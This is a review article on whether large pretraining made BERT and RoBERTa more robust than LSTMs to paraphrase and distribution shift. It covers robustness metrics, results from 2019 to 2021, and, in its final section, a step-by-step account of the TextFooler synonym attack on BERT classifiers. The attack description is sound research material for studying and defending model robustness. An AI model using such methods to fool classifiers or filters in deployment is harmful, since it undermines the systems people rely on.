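# Did large-scale pretraining make language models robust to paraphrase? Evidence from LSTMs, BERT and RoBERTa, 2019 to 2021

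## The question, the models and the measures

Paraphrase robustness is the degree to which a language model gives the same answer to inputs with the same meaning. Researchers in natural language processing studied it closely between 2019 and 2021, because the field had just adopted large pretrained models. Before then, a typical text classifier was a small network that learned its task from labelled examples, and only its word vectors were pretrained. BERT, which Google released in 2018, and RoBERTa, which Facebook released in 2019, were large networks pretrained on billions of words of ordinary text before they were trained on labelled examples. They scored higher on almost every benchmark, and several research groups tested whether their answers also stayed the same when the input was reworded. Much larger models have since replaced both generations, so the results are now of historical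 interest.

In *TextAttack*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) gave a BERT-based classifier the film review "Perfect performance by the actor", and it returned "positive" with 99% confidence. When they replaced "Perfect" with "Spotless", it returned "negative" with 100% confidence.

The two versions pass the same verdict on the actor, so a system whose answers depended only on meaning would have treated them alike. Verma, Lal and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models*, argued that consistency under paraphrase is necessary for understanding language, though not sufficient. It is necessary because if the answer changes while the meaning stays the same, something other than meaning changed it. It is not sufficient because a classifier that calls every review positive never changes its answer, yet understands nothing. The argument also assumes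 that the two inputs mean the same thing, and much of the later dispute was about whether they did. Consistency also matters in practice, because a test set usually holds one wording of each input, while users choose their own.

Most of the studies used one of three tasks. In sentiment analysis, the model decides whether a review is positive or negative. In natural language inference, also known as textual entailment, it decides whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. In semantic similarity, it scores how close two sentences are in meaning, and researchers measure how well its scores correlate with human scores.

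Inference examples can be reworded in more ways than the earlier examples because either sentence can change. Verma and colleagues used a premise about the cost of guarding a G8 summit in Scotland and a hypothesis that the cost would probably exceed $150 million. Rewording the premise, the hypothesis or both produces three new pairs, and a robust model gives the same answer for each of them as for the original.

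### Static vectors and pretrained networks

The older classifiers started from static word vectors, a fixed list of numbers for each word that is the same in every sentence. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, produced one of the most widely used sets. They counted how often each word j occurs near each word i in a large body of text, called that count X_ij, and fitted two vectors (w and w̃) and two constants (b and b̃) per word so that

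w_i · w̃_j + b_i + b̃_j ≈ log X_ij

The equation is based on ratios of how often words appear near each other. In a corpus of six billion tokens (words or pieces of words), "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", while for "water" the ratio was close to one. The difference between the vectors for "ice" and "steam" has to reproduce these ratios, so it encodes what distinguishes the two words. Words that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar vectors.

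A second network then turned the sequence of vectors into an answer. An LSTM reads the words in order and updates an internal state at each one; a BiLSTM does this in both directions. The standard convolutional classifier, from *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (Kim, 2014), slides filters over windows of three to five words and keeps each filter's strongest response anywhere in the sentence. Each of these networks started with random values and learned only from the labelled examples. The smallest dataset in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the TextFooler attack, had about 9,000 training sentences from film reviews.

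BERT replaced this arrangement with a single large network, a Transformer. Each layer of a Transformer recomputes the vector of every word from the vectors of all the others, so "spotless" can have a different representation in a film review than in an advertisement for detergent. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained BERT mainly by picking 15% of the tokens in a passage and training the network to recover the originals from the text on both sides. They replaced four fifths of the picked tokens with a mask marker, and either replaced the rest with random tokens or left them unchanged. They also trained the network to judge whether one stretch of text actually followed another. The pretraining text consisted of 800 million words from books and 2,500 million words from Wikipedia.

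After pretraining, Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT by adding one output layer for the task and continuing to train every parameter on labelled examples, which took at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors. They described two sizes of BERT, with 110 million and 340 million parameters. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) kept BERT's architecture but changed the pretraining. They used 160 gigabytes of text instead of 16, trained for longer in bigger batches, chose new words to hide each time a passage was repeated, and dropped the task of predicting whether one passage followed another.

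Static word vectors are trained on very large amounts of unlabelled text, so it is misleading to describe this comparison as pretrained models against non-pretrained ones, as papers from the period often do. For instance, *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) counted an LSTM using word2vec vectors (a set much like GloVe) among the models without pretraining. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues also pointed out that GloVe's training text ran to roughly 840 billion tokens and BERT's to roughly 3 billion, although BERT went over its text about forty times. Kim's vectors came from 100 billion words of news, and even the smaller GloVe set used by Jin and colleagues came from 6 billion tokens. The vectors also improved accuracy noticeably: Kim's classifier scored 76.1% on film reviews with random starting vectors and 81.0% with pretrained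 ones.

So the comparison is between two kinds of pretraining, and the volume of text alone cannot explain a BERT advantage over GloVe. Static vectors carry only the word table over to the new task, while BERT carries over the whole network, including whatever it has learned about how words combine. Architecture and size also changed at the same time, which further complicates the comparison. ELMo, a system from early 2018, shows that these changes can be separated. It took context-sensitive word features from pretrained language models and fed them to task-specific networks, including BiLSTMs. A BiLSTM with ELMo features averaged 71.0 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, where the smaller BERT averaged 79.6. Most robustness studies left out this middle case and compared BERT with an LSTM on static vectors.

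### Three kinds of test

A natural shift is a difference between training and test text that comes from source, topic or style rather than from an attempt to fool a model. Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers on SST-2, which contains short judgements by professional film critics, and tested them on IMDb, which contains full-length reviews by ordinary viewers. The task is the same, but the IMDb reviews are new texts, not rewordings of the SST-2 sentences.

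In an average-case paraphrase test, a person, or a program that knows nothing about the model under test, rewrites each input, and the researcher checks whether the model's answer changes. The result estimates how often a typical rewording changes the answer.

A worst-case attack looks for the rewording that causes trouble. Jin and colleagues wrote the condition for success as

F(X_adv) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X_adv, X) ≥ ε

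Here F is the model, X the original text, X_adv the altered text, Sim an automatic score of how similar the two are, and ε the lowest score the attacker may accept. Morris and colleagues described such attacks as a search problem. The attacker has possible edits, constraints such as ε, and a method for choosing what to try next. It keeps querying the model until the model's answer changes or the options run out.

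If five words in a sentence each have fifty candidate replacements, there are more than 300 million ways to replace all five. Attackers don't try them all, and a few hundred queries are usually enough. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) counted an average of 317 queries per news item when they ran TextFooler against BERT.

A model can be robust to the average rewording and still fail on the worst one. Suppose a random rewording changes model A's answer 2% of the time and model B's answer 0.5% of the time, and treat each rewording as an independent draw. B changes its answer a quarter as often as A on a single rewording. But if an attacker tries 300 rewordings of every input, the chance that at least one changes the answer is 1 − 0.98³⁰⁰, or 99.8%, for A and 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or 78%, for B. B is still better, but the attack succeeds on most inputs for both models.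 In practice, rewordings of one sentence are not independent, and attackers do not draw at random, since they can use the model's confidence scores to steer towards an error.

Good accuracy under natural shifts doesn't guarantee robustness to paraphrase either. Suppose a classifier relies heavily on the word "perfect". Reviews from a new website will use the word about as often as the old ones did, and for the same reasons, so accuracy holds up, but a paraphrase can remove the word. Conversely, a model may treat synonyms alike and still do badly on reviews of products absent from its training data.

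Hendrycks and colleagues chose natural shifts because, they argued, adversarial examples often have little to do with real-world performance. That objection is fair if nobody is trying to fool the system. Jin and colleagues were concerned with security, where someone may be trying to do so, and the worst case is therefore the relevant one.

### The measures

Let N be the number of test inputs and C the number the model gets right before anyone alters them. C/N is then the ordinary, or clean, accuracy. Let S be the number of those C inputs that an attack turns into errors, and F the number of inputs whose prediction changes under a paraphrase. The measures are:

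- Generalization gap = accuracy on test data like the training data − accuracy on shifted data
- After-attack accuracy = (C − S) / N
- Attack success rate = S / C
- Flip rate = F / N

The generalization gap measures robustness to natural shifts. It should be reported with accuracy, because a model that guesses at random between two labels scores 50% on every test set and so has a gap of zero. Semantic similarity tasks are scored by correlation instead of accuracy.

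After-attack accuracy and attack success rate describe the same attack from two sides. The formulas in *SemRoDe* (2024), a later paper on training models to resist word substitutions, match the ones above. Attackers skip inputs that the model already gets wrong. Those inputs count as errors in after-attack accuracy, and they drop out of the success rate. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) applies the same restriction, so that a model's ordinary accuracy does not distort the figure. A little algebra links the two:

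attack success rate = 1 − after-attack accuracy / clean accuracy

Li and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 94.5% for BERT on news items and an after-attack accuracy of 19.1%. The formula gives a success rate of 79.8%, but their table lists 79.6%. *TextDecepter* (2020) instead uses "attack success rate" to mean the difference between the two accuracies, which here would be 75.4 points. Comparing success rates across papers therefore requires checking the definition first.

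After-attack accuracy also depends as much on the attacker as on the model, so a figure means little without the attacker's budget. Li and colleagues' BERT classifier kept 27.2% accuracy under an attack other than TextFooler with the same limits. They found that accuracy under attack fell as they allowed more candidate replacements per word, nearly levelling off at about fifty.

The flip rate is used for average-case paraphrases, and it detects changes in predictions that accuracy can miss. An invented example has ten reviews, five positive and five negative, each with one rewording.

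| Review | Correct label | Answer to original | Answer to rewording | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | positive | positive | |
| 2 | positive | positive | negative | yes |
| 3 | positive | positive | positive | |
| 4 | positive | negative | positive | yes |
| 5 | positive | positive | positive | |
| 6 | negative | negative | negative | |
| 7 | negative | negative | positive | yes |
| 8 | negative | positive | negative | yes |
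| 9 | negative | negative | negative | |
| 10 | negative | positive | positive | |

The model gets seven of the ten originals right and seven of the ten rewordings right, so its accuracy is 70% both times. But four of its ten answers change, a flip rate of 40%. Reviews 2 and 7 go from right to wrong and reviews 4 and 8 from wrong to right, which leaves accuracy the same. Verma and colleagues preferred the flip rate for this reason. They also counted flips away from wrong answers as failures, because a wrong answer should stay wrong if the meaning has not changed.

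Suppose an attacker now alters the seven originals that the model got right and makes it get five of them wrong. After-attack accuracy is 2/10, or 20%, and the attack success rate is 5/7, or 71%. The same model and the same ten reviews have now produced figures of 70%, 40%, 20% and 71%, all of them correct.

### What researchers could expect in 2019

Hidden-word prediction gave some reason to expect pretrained models to be robust to paraphrase. "Perfect", "flawless" and "spotless" all fit the gap in "a ___ performance by the lead", and training on a vast number of such gaps should bring their representations closer together. What a model learned from fine-tuning on reviews that contain "perfect" would then carry over to "spotless", even if "spotless" never occurred in the labelled data.

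Static vectors offer a cruder version of the same benefit. Kim found that the nearest neighbour of "bad" in the word2vec vectors was "good", presumably because the two words fit the same grammatical slots. After he fine-tuned the vectors on sentiment data, the nearest neighbours were "terrible", "horrible" and "lousy". But fine-tuning changes only the vectors of words that occur in the labelled examples. A contextual model can also use the rest of the sentence to tell praise from complaint. However, "terrible" fits the gap above just as well as "perfect" does, so predicting words from context separates the two only where the surrounding text indicates the tone.

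The reason to doubt that pretrained models would be robust to paraphrase was fine-tuning. Training on labelled examples rewards a model for using anything that predicts the label, and a single word is often enough. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) examined a task in which the model sees a claim and a reason and must choose which of two further statements connects them. BERT's best run reached 77%, three points below untrained people. When they withheld the claim and the reason, which makes the task meaningless, BERT still reached 71%, because words such as "not" in the candidate statements helped predict the correct choice. They then added a mirrored copy of every test item, with the claim negated and the correct choice swapped, so that these words appeared equally often in correct and incorrect choices. BERT's best run fell to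 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

This is an extreme case, with only 1,210 training examples. BERT also relied less on "not" than the BiLSTM did and used subtler cues. That could make it more robust to rewording, or just fragile in less obvious ways.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) reported a similar result with far more training data. BERT was fine-tuned on MNLI, a standard inference dataset of several hundred thousand sentence pairs, and then tested on pairs where word overlap suggests the wrong answer. "The judge called the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer called the judge", but BERT labelled every example of this type as an implication. The training data encouraged this mistake. Among the pairs in which the premise contained every word of the hypothesis, 2,158 supported the shortcut "same words, therefore implied" and 261 contradicted it.

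Here the model missed a change of meaning, whereas a paraphrase test measures whether a model overreacts to a change of wording. Both errors have much the same cause, which is that the model relies on individual words and largely ignores the sentence as a whole. McCoy and colleagues attributed the failure mostly to the fine-tuning data. Earlier work had shown that the same BERT model could match verbs to their subjects, so it had the grammatical information but didn't use it after fine-tuning. Even so, BERT did less badly than the three older models on most of these sentences.

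In early 2020, the question was still open. In *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020) asked whether the new models were more robust than recurrent networks or had the same flaws. Hendrycks and colleagues were also worried at first that BERT relied on accidental cues, but they went on to find that pretrained models usually lose less accuracy on new text.

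Both expectations could be correct. A network could represent most synonyms well, yet each of its answers could still depend on a handful of words. It would then handle nearly any rewording chosen without reference to the network, but fail against an attacker who searched for those words.

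## Tests on text from a different source

In April 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues published a broad comparison of old and new models on natural shifts. They trained each model on text from one source, then tested it on held-out text from the same source and, without further training, on text from a different one.

The tests used seven datasets. SST-2 and IMDb formed a pair, and each of the other five included information that could be used to split it, such as the type of restaurant reviewed.

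| Dataset | Task | Sources kept apart | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 and IMDb | positive or negative film review | critics' short judgements; viewers' full-length reviews | accuracy |
| Yelp | positive or negative restaurant review | American, Chinese, Italian and Japanese restaurants | accuracy |
| Amazon | star rating of a product review | five kinds of clothing; music; films | accuracy |
| STS-B | similarity of two sentences | image captions; video captions; headlines; news sentences | correlation with human scores |
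| ReCoRD | reading comprehension | CNN; Daily Mail | exact match |
| MNLI | inference | telephone calls; face-to-face talk; letters | accuracy |

The simplest of the thirteen models was a bag of words, which counts the words in a text and ignores their order. Seven more used static vectors. Six of these paired word2vec or GloVe with a plain average of the vectors, an LSTM or a convolutional network, and the seventh was a reading comprehension system called DocQA. The five pretrained Transformers were BERT Base, BERT Large, RoBERTa, ALBERT (a lighter relative of BERT) and DistilBERT (a smaller network trained to imitate BERT).

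The main finding, that pretrained Transformers often had smaller generalization gaps, is broadly right, but the evidence is much stronger on some datasets than on others.

### Captions and headlines

The largest differences were in semantic similarity. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained the models on image captions and tested them on video captions, the correlation between the word2vec LSTM's scores and human scores fell from 75.7 to 38.3, where 100 would be perfect. BERT Base's correlation fell from 91.8 to 89.5, and RoBERTa's went from 94.2 to 94.3. They highlighted this result in their introduction, and it is also the most favorable of the four shifts for RoBERTa.

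| Trained on → tested on | LSTM, word2vec | Convolutional, word2vec | BERT Base | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions → video captions | 75.7 → 38.3 | 81.8 → 62.0 | 91.8 → 89.5 | 94.2 → 94.3 |
| Video captions → image captions | 85.9 → 45.6 | 85.0 → 54.3 | 92.4 → 85.8 | 94.9 → 90.4 |
| Headlines → news sentences | 66.2 → −1.9 | 67.4 → 9.8 | 87.0 → 69.9 | 91.3 → 75.5 |
| News sentences → headlines | 46.7 → 10.3 | 49.8 → 23.7 | 78.8 → 73.0 | 86.8 → 83.9 |

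The LSTM's scores were essentially unrelated to the human scores, with a correlation of −1.9. Even RoBERTa lost almost 16 points on that shift.

The difference in these figures can't be attributed to pretraining alone, because the models also compared sentences in different ways. The older models turned each sentence into a vector separately and scored similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. BERT, under its standard fine-tuning procedure, reads both sentences as a single input, so it can directly compare "guitar" in one with "instrument" in the other. An LSTM that could match words across the two sentences might have held up better, and a BERT that had to encode them separately might have done worse. Hendrycks and colleagues tested neither, so we don't know how much of the difference comes from the comparison method.

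### Film reviews

Film reviews give a fairer comparison, since every model takes one text and returns one label. The table lists accuracies in both directions. The last column is the average of the two generalization gaps, calculated from the other columns.

| Model | SST-2 → SST-2 | SST-2 → IMDb | IMDb → IMDb | IMDb → SST-2 | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 80.6 | 73.9 | 85.9 | 78.3 | 7.2 |
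| Average, GloVe | 80.3 | 74.5 | 83.5 | 77.5 | 5.9 |
| LSTM, word2vec | 87.5 | 78.0 | 89.9 | 63.7 | 17.9 |
| LSTM, GloVe | 87.4 | 82.1 | 91.3 | 79.9 | 8.4 |
| Convolutional, word2vec | 85.3 | 81.0 | 91.0 | 83.0 | 6.2 |
| Convolutional, GloVe | 84.8 | 81.0 | 91.0 | 80.0 | 7.4 |
| BERT Base | 91.9 | 87.5 | 91.8 | 87.6 | 4.3 |
| BERT Large | 93.6 | 88.3 | 92.9 | 88.6 | 4.8 |
| RoBERTa | 95.6 | 92.8 | 94.3 | 91.0 | 3.1 |

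The best evidence that pretraining helped comes from the models trained on IMDb. The GloVe LSTM, both convolutional networks and BERT Base had similar accuracy on IMDb's own test set, between 91.0% and 91.8%. On SST-2 they scored between 79.9% and 87.6%, with BERT Base highest.

The two LSTMs differ only in their static word vectors, yet one lost 26 points going from IMDb to SST-2 and the other lost 11. The result of comparing BERT with an LSTM can therefore depend heavily on which LSTM is used.

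From SST-2 to IMDb the headline seems to fail. The GloVe convolutional network lost 3.8 points and BERT Base lost 4.4. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, described a flaw in the measure that accounts for this. The usual generalization gap, which they call the source drop, mixes the effect of the shift with any difference in difficulty between the two test sets. They proposed to add a target drop:

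Target drop = score when trained and tested on the target − score when trained on the source and tested on the target

The target drop measures how much a model's score falls when it trains on text from a different source than the test set. The convolutional network scores 91.0% on IMDb when trained there and 81.0% when trained on SST-2, a drop of 10.0 points, compared with 4.3 for BERT Base. The convolutional network finds IMDb's long reviews easier than SST-2's short sentences, so comparing its scores on the two datasets hides most of this loss.

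Averaging the gaps over both directions cancels the difference in difficulty, which raises the gap in one direction and lowers it in the other. All three pretrained models then have smaller gaps than all the older models, including the plain average of word2vec vectors, which has an average gap of 10.7 points (not shown in the table).

### Where the advantage shrinks

The same correction nearly erases the difference between DocQA and BERT Base in reading comprehension. When trained on CNN articles and tested on Daily Mail articles, DocQA lost 9.3 points and BERT Base lost 6.6. In the other direction, they gained 6.2 and 3.6 points. Hendrycks and colleagues noticed that the scores depended on the test set and suspected that one set was harder. Averaged over the two directions, DocQA lost 1.6 points and BERT Base lost 1.5. RoBERTa's score did not fall in either direction.

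On Yelp, the gaps were small for almost every model. After training on reviews of American restaurants, the GloVe LSTM's accuracy changed by +0.4, +1.2 and −0.2 points on reviews of Chinese, Italian and Japanese restaurants. RoBERTa's changed by −2.2, −1.2 and +0.4. Nearly all the Yelp scores are multiples of 0.2, which suggests test sets of about 500 reviews. At 90% accuracy, a set of that size has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so most of these changes are probably noise, though a few are not. From Italian to Chinese restaurants, the GloVe LSTM lost 6.4 points and RoBERTa lost 1.8. Because the LSTM lost little or no accuracy on most of these shifts, they can't show much about the benefits of pretraining.

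The MNLI results table has no LSTM to compare with BERT. BERT Base scored 81.4% on the telephone conversations it was trained on, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face talk. Its accuracy was steady across the three, but an older model's might have been just as steady at a lower level. The detailed Amazon results cover only BERT Base, whose accuracy held up between men's and women's clothing but fell sharply between baby clothing and music.

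This leaves film reviews as the cleanest support for the headline.

### Recognising unfamiliar text

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested whether a model's confidence drops when an input is unrelated to its task. They took classifiers trained on SST-2 film reviews and fed them text from five other datasets, including newsgroup posts about motorcycles and space. They treated low confidence in the chosen label as a sign of unfamiliar text, set a confidence threshold that caught 95% of the unrelated text, and counted how many film reviews it wrongly flagged.

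A detector that guesses at random would flag 95% of the reviews. The word2vec LSTM averaged 92.2%, so its confidence was almost useless for detection. The best of the older models, the GloVe convolutional network, averaged 63.1%. BERT Base averaged 33.0% and BERT Large 30.5%.

This is an advantage for a deployed system, which could pass doubtful inputs to a person. It has little to do with paraphrase, though, because a model should give a reworded film review the same answer as the original, not become less confident.

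### Size, distillation and data

Larger models did not have smaller gaps. BERT Large's score fell slightly more than BERT Base's from SST-2 to IMDb and from CNN to Daily Mail, and much more from headlines to news sentences (24.7 points against 17.1). Hendrycks and colleagues contrasted this with computer vision, where larger models had narrowed the gap. BERT Large was still more accurate on most of the shifted test sets. Calderon and colleagues later tested a much bigger collection of shifts and found that larger fine-tuned models did have smaller drops, mainly in classification.

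They also concluded that distillation can reduce robustness. In reading comprehension, DistilBERT lost 10.2 points from CNN to Daily Mail, while BERT Base lost 6.6. But DistilBERT gained 7.2 points in the other direction and BERT Base only 3.6, so the average change was the same for both models. DistilBERT was no less steady than BERT Base on Yelp and only slightly less steady on MNLI. These results are weak evidence that distillation reduces robustness, though the warning that compressed models need testing on new text is sensible.

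The finding that more diverse pretraining text improves generalization is based on RoBERTa's smaller gaps compared with BERT Large. But RoBERTa's pretraining differed from BERT's in several other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of diversity. RoBERTa was also worse at recognising unfamiliar text on the false alarm measure (43.0%), but the two models were almost equal on a measure that doesn't depend on a single threshold.

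Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that the pretrained models were more robust partly because of diverse training data and self-supervised training (learning from unlabelled data by predicting parts of it). They rejected the explanation that these models were just more accurate, since higher accuracy on familiar text does not reliably shrink the gap, as the models trained on IMDb illustrate. They also rejected the volume of data as a full explanation, because GloVe was trained on a large amount of text too. However, diversity and self-supervision do not separate BERT from GloVe very clearly, as GloVe's vectors also come from varied, unlabelled text. What a network learns to predict, and how much of it carries over to the new task, may matter more.

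### The same parser with and without BERT

For the claim about accuracy, they cited *Cross-Domain Generalization of Neural Constituency Parsers* (Fried, Kitaev and Klein, 2019), a study of parsers, which are programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences. Fried and colleagues trained a parser on the *Wall Street Journal* and tested it on other kinds of English, then replaced its input vectors with BERT and repeated the test. Because the rest of the parser stayed largely the same, this comes closer to isolating the effect of pretraining than a comparison of BERT with an unrelated LSTM.

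BERT cut the parser's errors by 50% on the *Wall Street Journal*, 55% on the Brown corpus of general English, 49% on web text and 38% on biomedical abstracts. Fried and colleagues concluded that pretraining helps on every type of text, but generally no more on new types than on familiar ones.

Their figures can also support the opposite conclusion. Without BERT, the parser's score fell from 91.5 on the newspaper to 79.1 on web text, a gap of 12.4 points. With BERT it fell from 95.7 to 89.3, a gap of 6.4. By the measure that Hendrycks and colleagues used, BERT roughly halved the gap. But the error rate was about two and a half times as high on web text in both cases, so BERT did not reduce the relative increase in errors. The gap in points is more useful to someone who cares how many sentences come out right, while the relative increase is more informative about whether BERT has a special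 ability to cope with new text.

BERT's benefit was smaller on biomedical text. Fried and colleagues thought the benefit might depend on how closely the new text resembled the books and Wikipedia articles in BERT's pretraining data. Test text from a different source than the fine-tuning data may still resemble the pretraining data.

### Question answering

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, ran a more tightly controlled experiment using SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages in which each answer is a stretch of the passage. They repeated SQuAD's procedure for collecting questions, with the same instructions to paid workers, on new Wikipedia articles, *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. They then tested more than 100 existing SQuAD models on the new questions. F1, the score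 they used, measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and a correct one.

| | SQuAD | New York Times | Reddit | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF (LSTM-based) | 77.2 | 73.8 | 59.6 | 56.2 |
| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 85.9 | 82.7 | 72.6 | 69.2 |
| BERT Large | 92.7 | 90.6 | 81.2 | 80.8 |
| Humans | 95.1 | 95.0 | 92.2 | 92.1 |

On new Wikipedia articles the models scored almost as well as before, so the procedure had not made the questions harder. On Amazon reviews, BiDAF lost 21.0 points, the version with ELMo's context-sensitive features lost 16.7 and BERT Large lost 11.9. This is one of the few comparisons to include a model like the ELMo version, which is between static vectors and a fully pretrained network, and its loss was also between the other two.

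The pretrained models were more robust in that they had smaller gaps between their SQuAD and Amazon scores. However, when Miller and colleagues plotted every model's Amazon score against its SQuAD score, old and new models lay close to a single straight line with a slope of 1.36, so each extra point on SQuAD went with about 1.36 points on Amazon. BERT Large led BiDAF by 15.5 points on SQuAD, which would predict a lead of about 21 on Amazon. The actual lead was 24.6, so most of BERT's advantage on the new text was what one would expect from any model that good at SQuAD.

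Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, extended this approach to more than 350 Transformers and 16 datasets. They counted a model as robust only if it scored higher than its SQuAD result predicted. Among fully fine-tuned models, architecture made no difference to robustness, and size had no strong relation to it. Models that answered without fine-tuning, or from a few examples in the prompt, did better than predicted. Further fine-tuning of GPT-style models reduced this advantage, which fits the suspicion that fine-tuning teaches shortcuts. Because all the models were pretrained Transformers, the study can't show what pretraining added.

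SQuAD scores predicted models' scores less well when an adversary had added a misleading sentence to the passages. When Miller and colleagues ran the same models on such passages, SQuAD scores explained 73% of the variation in scores, compared with 89% for Amazon reviews and 97% for the *New York Times*.

### The study of noisy data

*Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* (Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral, 2022) tested the effect of noise in the training labels instead. Mishra and colleagues took ten of the same models, flipped 0%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the labels in the SST-2 and IMDb training sets, and left the test reviews unchanged.

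Their robustness score divides the change in the share of flipped labels by the resulting change in accuracy, and averages this over the steps. LSTMs scored 245, simple models such as the bag of words 136, pretrained Transformers 110 and convolutional networks 87. The score doesn't account for how accurate a model is, so a model with low accuracy does well if that accuracy hardly changes. A plain sum of word2vec vectors scored highest, and its best accuracy was 80.8% with clean labels and 80.5% with 30% flipped.

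The accuracies are less clear-cut. With 30% of labels flipped, the best accuracies that Mishra and colleagues list are 88.7% for RoBERTa, 88.0% for BERT Large, 82.9% for the word2vec LSTM and 80.4% for BERT Base. Compared with training on clean labels, RoBERTa lost 6.2 points and the word2vec LSTM lost 3.3, so the LSTM was steadier but still less accurate. Another table in the same paper puts RoBERTa at 69.8% and BERT Large at 72.5%, well below the LSTM, and the paper does not reconcile the two tables.

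The study flipped labels without changing the wording of the test inputs, so it is not evidence against paraphrase robustness. A powerful pretrained network may plausibly learn wrong labels more readily than a simple one, which would matter to anyone with carelessly labelled data.

### Were the shifts hard enough?

Later researchers questioned whether the early test sets differed enough from the training text. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, singled out SST-2 and IMDb, which both consist of film reviews. The pair scored 84.6 out of 100 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, the third highest of the 21 pairs of sentiment datasets they compared.

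BOSS, a harder benchmark, was built from dissimilar sources on which a trained model did badly. T5, a later pretrained Transformer, scored 90.9% on the Amazon reviews it was fine-tuned on and 92.7% on IMDb, but only 49.9% on tweets. In natural language inference, it fell from 89.4% on MNLI to 36.2% on ANLI, whose examples people wrote specifically to fool models. According to *Robustness in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, BOSS was still in frequent use two years after it was built.

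*GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reported that 21 pretrained models lost about 20% of their original score on average when tested on 15 test sets from other sources. The best model fell from 89.2 to 74.6. People scored 81.3 on the same test sets, so part of the fall came from the tests being hard or ambiguous for anyone.

Calderon and colleagues took this objection further by measuring more than 14,000 shifts. They found that a large source drop often meant only that the new test set was harder, and that challenge sets exaggerate the problem. Shifts between ordinary topics were typically mild but sometimes severe. The large RoBERTa model lost an average of 3.0 points in sentiment analysis and 1.5 in inference, but 23.9 in a task that asks for the sentiment towards particular features of a product. The objection applies fairly strongly to BOSS, since Yuan and colleagues chose test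 sets partly for the size of the drop.

These benchmarks give good reason to doubt that pretrained models were robust in absolute terms, and Hendrycks and colleagues had themselves claimed only moderate robustness. But none of the benchmarks included an LSTM, so they don't show that the advantage over older models disappears on harder shifts. That advantage was very large on the hardest shift in the similarity tests, from headlines to news sentences. The models in those tests also compared sentences in different ways, though, so it is unclear how much of the advantage came from pretraining.

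### From new text to new wording

Natural shifts change wording, topic and style together. An IMDb review differs from an SST-2 sentence in length, author, film and wording, so a lower score could be due to any or all of these differences. The tests also never include the same content in two wordings, so they cannot be used to calculate a flip rate.

Some evidence suggests that wording was not the main difficulty in question answering. Miller and colleagues labelled 192 questions from each test set by hand according to what a reader must do to answer them. The reader had to match a word in the question to a synonym in the passage for 39.1% of the SQuAD questions and 36.5% of the Amazon ones, yet the average score was 17.4 points lower on Amazon. Questions that required world knowledge to connect their wording to the passage's were more common in the Amazon set (18.8%, compared with 8.3% in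 SQuAD), but the full set of categories explained almost none of the drop in score.

*Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* (2024) later separated style from topic for one of its tasks by using a shifted test set in which each item is a restyled copy of an item in the original test set. The subject and correct label stay the same within each pair, so if the restyling preserved the meaning, a change in the model's answer must come from the new wording.

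## Synonym attacks aimed at each model

Synonym attacks change an input's wording but are meant to keep its topic and correct label. They measure the effect of worst-case rewording, not typical rewording.

TextFooler, which Jin and colleagues released in July 2019, was one of the first synonym attacks on BERT classifiers. Researchers usually compared newer attacks with it.

### How TextFooler works

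The attacker can submit text to a model and read off its label and confidence, but cannot see its parameters or training data. TextFooler starts by looking for the words that matter most to the answer. It deletes each word w_i from the text X in turn and measures how far the model's score for the correct label Y falls:

I(w_i) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w_i)

If the deletion is enough to change the answer, the formula also adds the rise in the new label's score. TextFooler then works through the words from the highest I to the lowest, skipping function words such as "the" and "when". For each word it does the following:

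1. It collects up to 50 candidate replacements whose vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the vector of the original word.
2. It drops candidates that are a different part of speech.
3. It puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and drops those that make the sentence too dissimilar. The similarity score comes from the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a whole sentence into one vector.
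4. It submits the surviving sentences to the model. If any of them changes the answer, the attack has succeeded, and it returns the one most similar to the original. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that lowers the model's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

Ordinary static word vectors often put antonyms close together, so Jin and colleagues used vectors adjusted by counter-fitting, a 2016 method that pulls known synonyms together and pushes known antonyms apart. The adjusted vectors still don't account for context, which the sentence filter is meant to correct. In the phrase "like a south of the border melrose place", TextFooler replaced "place" with "spot" when it used the filter and with "mise" when it didn't.

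The similarity filter did not protect BERT much. When Jin and colleagues removed it, BERT's accuracy after the attack fell from 11.5% to 6.2% on short film reviews and from 13.6% to 11.2% on long ones. The filter may also be looser than their prose suggests. The prose describes a comparison with the original sentence, but the pseudocode compares each new version with the partly altered text, which would let small losses of similarity add up.

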